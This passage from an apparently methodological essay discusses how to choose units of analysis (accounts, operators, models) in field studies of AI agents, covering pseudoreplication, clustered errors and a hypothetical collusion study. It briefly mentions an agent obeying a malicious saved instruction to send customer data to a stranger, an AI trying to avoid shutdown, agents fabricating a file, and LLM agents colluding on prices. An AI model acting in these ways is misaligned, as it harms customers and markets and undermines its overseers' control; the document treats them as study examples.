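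The correlations can't replace $\rho$ in the design effect, because they compare an agent with its owner rather than two agents with the same owner. If the owner's posts captured everything the two agents had in common, the correlation between them would be the square of the reported one, or about 0.03 for capital letters. At that level, 1,000 accounts in groups of 20 would be equivalent to about 640 independent ones. The equivalent number is probably much lower for people with many agents, since they may give every agent the same instructions. This can't be checked with Luo and colleagues' data, because almost every owner has only one linked agent.

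Luo and colleagues avoid one kind of pseudoreplication by combining each agent's posts into a single score per feature. The agents in the sample wrote a median of two posts, but one wrote 2,086, and combining the posts keeps that agent from counting more than the others.

### Personality files, models and rules

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, varied the layers directly. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 scheduled checks each. One agent had the default settings. Four had different personality files, four ran different models (GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7), and four had different rules about autonomy and memory. All agents outside the model group ran Gemini 2.5 Flash.

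| What differed | Average words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 4 to 11 |
| Default agent | 92 | 8 | 8 |

Personality files had by far the largest effect on length. The longest writer, Explainer, averaged 28 times as many words as Oracle, which was instructed in its file to speak rarely. The model mattered less, though length still more than doubled between GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.7. Rules and memory had little effect on length, but that group had the widest range of communities. Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence in their abstract, but when comparing the results they conclude that no layer dominates on every measure, which fits the table better.

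The size of these ranges also depends on how extreme the settings were. Two mildly different personality files would have produced a smaller gap than the files for a near-silent oracle and an eager teacher did. The results therefore show how far each layer can move an agent, not how much of the variation among ordinary Moltbook agents each layer explains. This may be why Wilson and colleagues found such large effects of configuration while Luo and colleagues found only faint traces of the owner.

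More seriously, each configuration had only one agent. Ghost, which had no memory, used 11 communities, and Sentinel, which had the same low autonomy but kept its memory, used four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that losing its memory stopped Ghost from settling into habits. But an agent that happens to enter several communities early in the week might keep receiving replies there, and a second Ghost might have used only five. The 400 checks can't rule this out because they all come from the same agent, so treating them as 400 replicates of the configuration would be pseudoreplication.

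The comparison between the default agent and the other models is also flawed because their scheduled prompts differed. The default agent was told to engage according to its personality file, while the model group was told only to engage with the platform. Any difference between the default agent and the other models could come partly from this wording. The four agents in the model group received the same prompt, so comparisons among them don't have this problem.

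### Are different models independent?

A sample of ten models may contain fewer than ten independent observations, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

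Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. However, random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models, so some of the agreement may come from the questions.

Counting models by name can give the wrong total, just as counting accounts by name can. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. If one is a version of the other, counting them as two models is a false split.

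Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, all 20 would have rejected only about 0.3% of them. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly with any competent firm, but it shows that the 20 firms' decisions can be far from independent.

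In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended writing requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

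Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to one request will look similar because they share a topic and format. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond what a shared topic and format would produce. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are unusually alike.

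They don't dispute that answers are concentrated. In their own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. In field studies, agents with different operators usually work from different instructions and memories, so they may be less alike than these tests suggest.

### What panels of models are worth

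Some researchers have calculated effective sample sizes for language models directly, usually because they want several models to vote on an answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The first five supplied 90% of that. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6, though adding models with less similar errors could. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

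Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, helps explain why. For each question, a model's repeated answers varied almost independently around that model's own average, so repetition cancels out the variation but not the error in the average. Different models often had the same error, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors weren't clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, unlike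 in Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data.

These figures come from models answering the same question, so they don't give the value of $\rho$ for Moltbook accounts, which read different threads and follow different instructions. They do show that using different models doesn't guarantee independence.

### Standard errors that allow for groups

The most common remedy keeps every account in the analysis but calculates the standard error by group. For an average, the clustered standard error is

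$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g} e_i\right)^2$$

where $e_i$ is the difference between account $i$ and the overall average, and $g$ is an operator. The method adds up the differences within each operator before squaring them. If an operator's 20 accounts are all 0.1 above average, they add $2^2 = 4$ to the sum. Treated as independent, they would add only $20 \times 0.1^2 = 0.2$.

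An account can belong to both an operator and a model. Two-way clustering handles this by calculating the variance once clustered by operator and once by model, adding the two, and subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of operator and model, which would otherwise count twice. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) clustered by question and by person in a study where a model answered up to 116 survey questions in the role of each of 2,700 invented people. Clustering does not change the estimated effects, and the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

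Comments may need to be clustered by thread as well as by operator. In *MoltNet*, 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were themselves hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Comments in one thread therefore aren't independent, even if they all come from different operators.

All of these methods assume that the groups are independent of one another. Clustering by operator does not account for a cause that affects every operator, such as a change to Moltbook's instruction file. It also requires knowing which accounts each operator runs. If a researcher mistakes one operator's accounts for those of 20 people, the standard error will usually be too small.

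### Too few groups

Clustered standard errors are unreliable, and usually too small, when there are few groups. Statisticians often worry when there are fewer than 20 to 50 groups, or at higher counts if a few groups hold most of the data. Studies usually have enough operators to avoid this problem, but nearly always have too few models. A study with thousands of accounts and four models has only four groups for any conclusion about models. With four groups, a common correction requires an effect to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 2, but it works poorly if most accounts run the same model.

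The formula fails when the sample contains only one model. Differences from the overall average always add up to zero, so the clustered standard error for a single group is zero. Software that reported this zero would make the least informative sample look perfectly precise.

Multilevel models take another approach and estimate how much variation belongs to each layer. A simple version is

$$y_i = \mu + u_{\text{operator}} + v_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

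where $y_i$ is the outcome for account $i$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $u$ and $v$ are the departures from it due to the account's operator and model, and $e_i$ is what remains. The variances of $u$, $v$ and $e$ then show directly which layer makes accounts alike. But if each operator has one account, as nearly all of Moltbook's declared owners do, the data can't separate $u$ from $e$. If there are only three or four models, the variance of $v$ depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions. Each operator also needs to use several models, or each model several operators, before the two can be told apart.

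A researcher who doesn't know the groups can repeat the analysis under several plausible groupings and values of $\rho$. A finding that holds with an effective sample size of 150 is much safer to rely on than one that holds only if all 1,000 accounts are independent.

### Field experiments

In an experiment, the unit of assignment limits the number of independent observations. Suppose a platform tests a new instruction on the 1,000 accounts of the 50 operators. If it assigns all of an operator's accounts to either the old or the new instruction, the experiment has 50 units, and analysing the accounts as 1,000 independent units would be pseudoreplication.

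Giving the new instruction to half of each operator's accounts would make the estimate much more precise, because differences between operators would cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same effect for every operator, the variance of the estimate would be nearly ten times smaller. However, this works only if the instruction doesn't spread to the operator's other accounts. It could spread through a shared memory file, or an operator who noticed the change could copy it by hand.

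Agents with different operators can also affect each other because they read the same forum. Suppose 40% of agents instructed to cite sources do so, and 10% of untreated agents also cite sources because some copy the treated agents. Without the experiment, only 2% of either group would have cited sources. Comparing the groups gives an effect of 30 percentage points, although the rate among treated agents actually rose by 38. Competition can instead exaggerate the effect. If treated agents gain upvotes that untreated agents would otherwise have received, the comparison shows a benefit even though the total number of votes is unchanged. Wilson and colleagues' 13 agents could have affected each other in these ways because they all read and posted on the same public site.

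Researchers can measure spillovers by first assigning each community a share of agents to treat, such as 0%, 20% or 80%, and then choosing which of its agents to treat. They can then compare the untreated agents across the three groups of communities. Moltbook partly suits this design because 85.6% of the accounts in *MoltNet* took part in only one community. But the remaining accounts can carry the treatment between communities, and only 190 of the 5,154 communities had at least 100 posts. An experiment on this population of 148,335 accounts would therefore have at most about 190 reasonably active units, of very unequal size.

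## How to match the unit to the research question

Clustered standard errors and multilevel models both start from a unit that the researcher has already chosen. That choice should come from the research question, and researchers can make it in six steps, ideally before they see any results:

1. State the quantity the study will estimate.
2. Name the layer where the relevant decision, mechanism or responsibility lies.
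3. Take that layer as the unit of analysis, even if the records don't show it directly.
4. Find the nearest proxy that the records do show.
5. Estimate how often the proxy produces false merges and false splits.
6. Repeat the analysis at one finer unit and one coarser unit.

The second step is the hardest because one event can involve several layers. Suppose a company's agent reads a malicious instruction, saves it and emails customers' data to a stranger. A study of liability would count the company, because it is responsible for its agent. A study of contagion would count the installation, because the instruction persists in its memory. A study of model safety would count the model, because the tendency to obey such instructions may come from it.

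Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, draw a similar distinction for the law between thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out AI agents with stable goals of their own, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. For a field study, thin identity roughly means counting operators.

| Research question | Unit | Reason | Possible proxy |
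|---|---|---|---|
| How much load do agents put on a platform? | Account or session | Accounts take up storage and sessions use computing power, whoever runs them | Account identifier, or requests close together in time |
| How concentrated is control? | Operator | One party can direct all its accounts at once | Payment details |
| How does a malicious instruction spread? | Installation with its memory | A saved instruction can affect every later session | Access key, with the dates of any known memory wipes |
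| How many agents share a flaw? | Model | Copies have the same weights and tend to fail in the same way | Model version in the provider's log |
| How do agents coordinate within a task? | Model instance | Each instance acts on the text in its own context | Separate transcripts for the parent and its subagents |
| Do sellers in a market collude? | Independent decision-maker, usually the operator | A single party can't collude with itself | Payout account or company registration |
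| Which agent product works better? | Scaffold (the product) | The same model can perform differently in different scaffolds | Product name and version |

The model is the right unit only for behaviour that comes from the weights. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare a model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine it. Memory, tools and past interactions also shape what an agent does, and two agents with the same model each develop their own history. For this reason, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following individual agents over time, as epidemiologists follow people.

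The proposed study would follow each agent for a fixed number of units of work, such as tasks, starting with its first. This makes sense for questions about risk because, after a month, an agent that handles 500 tasks a day has had 100 times as many chances to fail as one that handles five.

Comparisons of products need more care because a product's results also depend on the model inside it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines the unit for any reported result as the combination of the model, the software around it (the scaffold), the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that gives it authority. If one product ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and another on Kimi K2.5, a researcher couldn't attribute the difference in their results to the scaffolds. The product's version matters too. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 coding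 agents, ties each to a specific commit because several were changing during the study.

Sometimes the records identify a layer, such as the underlying model, but don't support conclusions about it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) uses the incident as its unit and draws on 27 sessions with about 3,000 tool calls. A DeepSeek model served about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%. But the study didn't trace each mistaken hypothesis to a model, so it makes no claim about whether a different model would have avoided the mistake.

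### Do agents on a marketplace raise prices together?

Suppose 40 accounts on a marketplace sell the same phone charger, each with an agent that sets its price, and a researcher has 200 days of price records.

The researcher first has to decide what "together" means. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) divides collusion into coordination, which may be open or tacit, and prices above the competitive level. Measuring the second part requires cost data, so the researcher starts with coordination and counts the days on which both sellers in a pair raised their prices. Each seller raised its price on 20 of the 200 days. If sellers chose their days independently, both sellers in a pair would raise their prices on the same day an average of $20 \times 20 / 200 = 2$ times.

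The relevant decision, whether to compete on price, belongs to the operator, who keeps the profit and can overrule the agents. Operators don't appear in the price records, so the researcher asks the marketplace which accounts pay out to the same bank account. This gives 20 operators, one with 16 accounts, one with six, and 18 with one each. Each operator's accounts always raise their prices on the same days.

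| Unit | Number of units | Pairs | Average days on which both raised prices | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 40 | 780 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Operator | 20 | 190 | 1.6 | 2 |

The answer reverses. Accounts raise prices together more than twice as often as chance would predict, while operators do so less often than chance. Of the 780 pairs of accounts, 135 have the same operator and coincide on all 20 days. The other 645 coincide on 1.6 days on average:

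$$\frac{135 \times 20 + 645 \times 1.6}{780} \approx 4.8$$

The result for operators is unlikely to be noise. If the researcher shuffled each operator's dates many times, about 95% of the averages would fall between 1.8 and 2.2. An average of 1.6 could arise if sellers hoping to win a rival's customers held their prices when the rival raised its own. A shared rise in wholesale costs would raise the average, so a researcher who found a high average would need to rule that out.

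The operator is the right unit for studying collusion, while the account is the right unit for measuring how often a shopper comparing two listings would see both prices rise on the same day.

Other measures of coordination also change with the unit. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* uses the standard deviation of sellers' asking prices, where a low value suggests that sellers are aligning their prices. Suppose the 16 accounts charge $12, the six accounts charge $11, and the remaining sellers are split evenly between $10 and $14. The standard deviation is $1.39 by account and $1.91 by operator, so the sellers look more closely aligned when the researcher counts accounts.

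### How a linkage error could change the answer

The researcher tests the payout rule on accounts whose owners the marketplace has verified. The rule correctly links 57 of 60 pairs with the same operator and wrongly links one of 500 pairs with different operators. These error rates are good, but if the rule misses one pair of an operator's accounts, it may well miss all of that operator's pairs, for example because the operator opened a separate bank account for each marketplace account.

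If the rule had missed the operator with six accounts, there would appear to be 25 operators and the average would be 2.5 days, which is above chance. Pairwise recall would still be 89%. If the rule had missed the operator with 16 accounts, the average would be 5.3 days. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence about these two operators, and the researcher should check them by hand before improving the rule for the other operators.

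False merges are dangerous for the opposite reason. If two colluding rivals shared a payment agent and the rule merged them, the pair the study most needed to examine would disappear from the data.

### A coarser unit can reveal a smaller group

An average across all operators can also hide a few that coordinate. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)*, prices rose by 36% in experiments with three patient agents (those that weighted future profits heavily), by 11% with four and by only 3% with five. If the same holds outside the laboratory, coordination among all 20 operators is unlikely, but a smaller group might manage it. In a market where three operators run five accounts, a researcher who counted accounts would expect almost no effect on prices, although the experiments suggest that it could be large.

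The researcher therefore considers pricing software as a coarser unit. Suppose eight of the 20 operators use the same product. Merging them into one unit would remove the 28 pairs among them, so the researcher keeps the operators separate and compares pairs that share the product with pairs that don't. The 28 pairs raised prices together on an average of 3.0 days, compared with about 1.4 days for the other 162. By chance, the average for 28 pairs would usually fall between 1.5 and 2.5 days, so the eight operators deserve a closer look.

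A shared model might explain the pattern without any agreement among the operators. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models bid in a simulated auction under three prompts each. After removing the effect of information visible to all bidders, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between bids from two copies of the same model and almost none between bids from different models. The eight operators' price increases have a correlation of about 0.06. The comparison is rough because it sets the dates of price increases against the sizes of bids, but it suggests that the researcher should ask which model the software uses before alleging a conspiracy.

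### The same problem in a real auction

Xu and colleagues also studied a real market, in which companies called builders bid to have their block of transactions added to the Ethereum blockchain. Over one day, they measured how often each bidder held the highest bid. The Herfindahl index of concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0655 for 40 bidding identities. Grouping the identities into 23 operators raised the index to 0.2277 and lowered the effective number of bidders from about 15 to 4.4, although the bids were the same.

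Some of the most suspicious behaviour in this market came from operators who bid under more than one identity. Xu and colleagues found five pairs of identities, each pair run by a single operator, whose bids had correlations of up to 0.992 and which rarely overtook one another. Running several identities is lawful there, but a collusion test that looked for similar bids would flag these pairs first.

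Comparing bids is a good way to find accounts run by the same operator. At one threshold, it identified 95.8% of the known same-operator pairs, with an apparent false-positive rate of 5.4%. The true rates could be quite different, because the 24 known pairs came from only six operators. At the measured rates, comparing all 780 pairs of accounts in the invented marketplace would give about 129 correct links and 35 false ones.

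Those 35 pairs would also be the rivals that behaved most alike. A researcher who used similar prices to decide which accounts belong together might merge any colluding operators and then find no collusion. Xu and colleagues left out links based on similar bids when they measured how closely separate operators' bids moved together. The safest approach is to use evidence of ownership to link accounts and keep the price data for the collusion test.

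Such evidence is often incomplete. The two sources that Xu and colleagues used to identify operators covered only 24 of 48 builders, because neither could identify a builder that hadn't won a block. The builders also don't use language models, so the auction shows how much the counting rule can matter but provides little evidence about how AI agents bid.

### When does an account count as an agent?

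Researchers disagree about what they need to know before calling an account an agent. Price and colleagues treat every Moltbook account as an agent, so they limit their claims to the active accounts they could see and avoid claims about who was behind an account or what that party intended.

The study also tested whether a few accounts explained the extreme inequality in upvotes. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837 without the 16 accounts that received the most upvotes, so the high inequality doesn't depend only on them. But these figures don't measure inequality among operators.

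How much a mistake matters depends on the claim. Wrongly counting one operator as several doesn't affect an estimate of how many accounts Moltbook's servers have to support. In the marketplace, the same mistake could lead a regulator to investigate a single company for collusion because its agents appear to belong to separate companies.

Lee and colleagues count a population of accounts as a society of agents only if each agent is autonomous and has an objective that it can pursue even when this conflicts with other agents or the platform. Two agents can have the same kind of objective, such as profit, as long as each pursues its own. Lee and colleagues think Moltbook provides only limited evidence of either property, because its public records don't show how much users direct their agents.

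Reid and colleagues set a less demanding technical test, which requires the system to plan, act and observe the result in a loop. A script that posts the same advertisement every hour would fail this test, even if it had an ordinary Moltbook account.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why separate objectives matter. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either one gets what she wants, Anna can take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law must treat them as one.

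Under the same test, one operator's agents could count as separate units. Suppose the operator with 16 accounts tells each agent to maximise the profit of its own account. The agents might undercut one another, so a researcher predicting prices would do better to treat them as 16 competitors. Under competition law, though, they would still count as one decision-maker.

Lee and colleagues' standard protects against the serious error of describing an operator's strategy as the agents' choice. But it would be too strict as a condition for counting accounts at all. If the 16 accounts followed a fixed pricing rule, they would fail the test of autonomy, yet buyers would still pay the higher prices. It seems best to require evidence of autonomy for claims about what agents decide, and to include accounts without that evidence in studies of what happens to a market or platform.

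Reid and colleagues argue that the subject of analysis must be the whole system of interacting agents. In one experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. Other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it. A researcher could not explain this failure from one agent's record alone, because the later agents were responding to a file that another agent had created.

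This approach is most useful when each agent's behaviour seems reasonable on its own. On the marketplace, every operator might match small price increases by others, and prices could rise steeply without any operator having planned it. Someone who examined operators one at a time could miss this.

But a study of one system has a sample of one. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) treats a researcher, the agent's software, its memory, its tools and the rules for using them as a single environment, observed for almost four months. It had no comparable environment without agents, so it compares only patterns within the environment and avoids claiming that agents made the work more productive. Similarly, a study that treated the invented marketplace as one unit could show that prices rose, but would need other markets to find out why.

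The whole system also can't replace its parts as the unit of analysis when someone has to act on the result. Reid and colleagues sort systems by whether one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations follow shared rules, or nobody has overall authority. A researcher needs to know something about a system's operators to place it in one of these groups.

### When operators are hidden

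One objection to this procedure is that outside researchers usually can't identify operators, so choosing the operator as the unit may seem pointless.

If the marketplace refused to share its payout data, a researcher could still calculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about ownership. The price records would show 135 pairs of accounts that always raised prices on the same day. The average for separate operators would be 1.6 days if all of these pairs shared an operator and 4.8 days if none did. The value expected by chance, 2 days, lies between these, so public data alone can't show whether operators coordinate, and the study should report that.

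These limits assume that only accounts with identical dates could share an operator. If operators might also stagger their accounts' price increases, the range would be wider.

Other conclusions may hold across the whole range. If every account had equal sales, the effective number of sellers would be 5.2 when all the synchronised accounts shared an operator and 40 when none did. A researcher could therefore say that the market had at least five effective sellers without knowing who ran the accounts.

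The researcher can also ask the marketplace to do the linkage itself and release only the averages. That would protect the operators' identities, but readers would have to trust the marketplace's linkage rule unless it published the error rates.

### When no single unit is right

A second objection is that an agent's behaviour depends on several layers at once, so any single unit leaves something out. Some questions don't have a clear answer even in principle. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries to avoid being shut down. Ending one conversation stops the agent if each conversation gives rise to its own goals, but if every copy of the model has the same goals, the other copies are left to pursue them. A researcher searching a provider's logs for such attempts would have good reason to count them both by model and by conversation.

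Reporting results for several units is a good answer to this objection, as long as each result has its own conclusion. The marketplace study could report that shoppers often see prices rise together, that separate operators raise prices together less often than chance would predict, and that eight users of one product are an exception. These findings can all be true because they describe different things.

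Researchers would mislead readers if they calculated all of these results and then presented whichever one supports their theory. They should therefore name the main unit in advance and label the others as checks. If a check gives a different answer, they should explain the difference rather than average the results. Here, the 135 same-operator pairs account for the difference.

### A reporting checklist

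Readers can only judge a count if they know the rules behind it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures and security problems, states its rules clearly. It counts records, combines reports of the same event, and gives a campaign one record however many malicious files it involved. It also explains that its percentages describe records and not the people or systems affected, so 10% of its records could involve far more or far less than 10% of the victims.

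A field study of agents can provide the same information in a short table. The last column shows what the entries would be for the marketplace study.

| Item | What to report | Marketplace study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The kind of thing the conclusion is about | Operator |
| Identity rule | When two records belong to the same unit | Both accounts pay out to the same bank account |
| Window | The period of the study, and how close together actions must be to count as joint | 200 days; increases on the same day |
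| Inclusion rule | What a unit must do to be in the sample | Sell the charger throughout the 200 days |
| Linkage method and error rates | The evidence for each link, and how the method performed on known cases | Payout data from the marketplace; found 57 of 60 same-operator pairs and wrongly linked 1 of 500 others |
| Results at other units | The same measure at a finer and a coarser unit | 4.8 days by account and 3.0 among users of one pricing product, compared with 1.6 by operator and 2 by chance |
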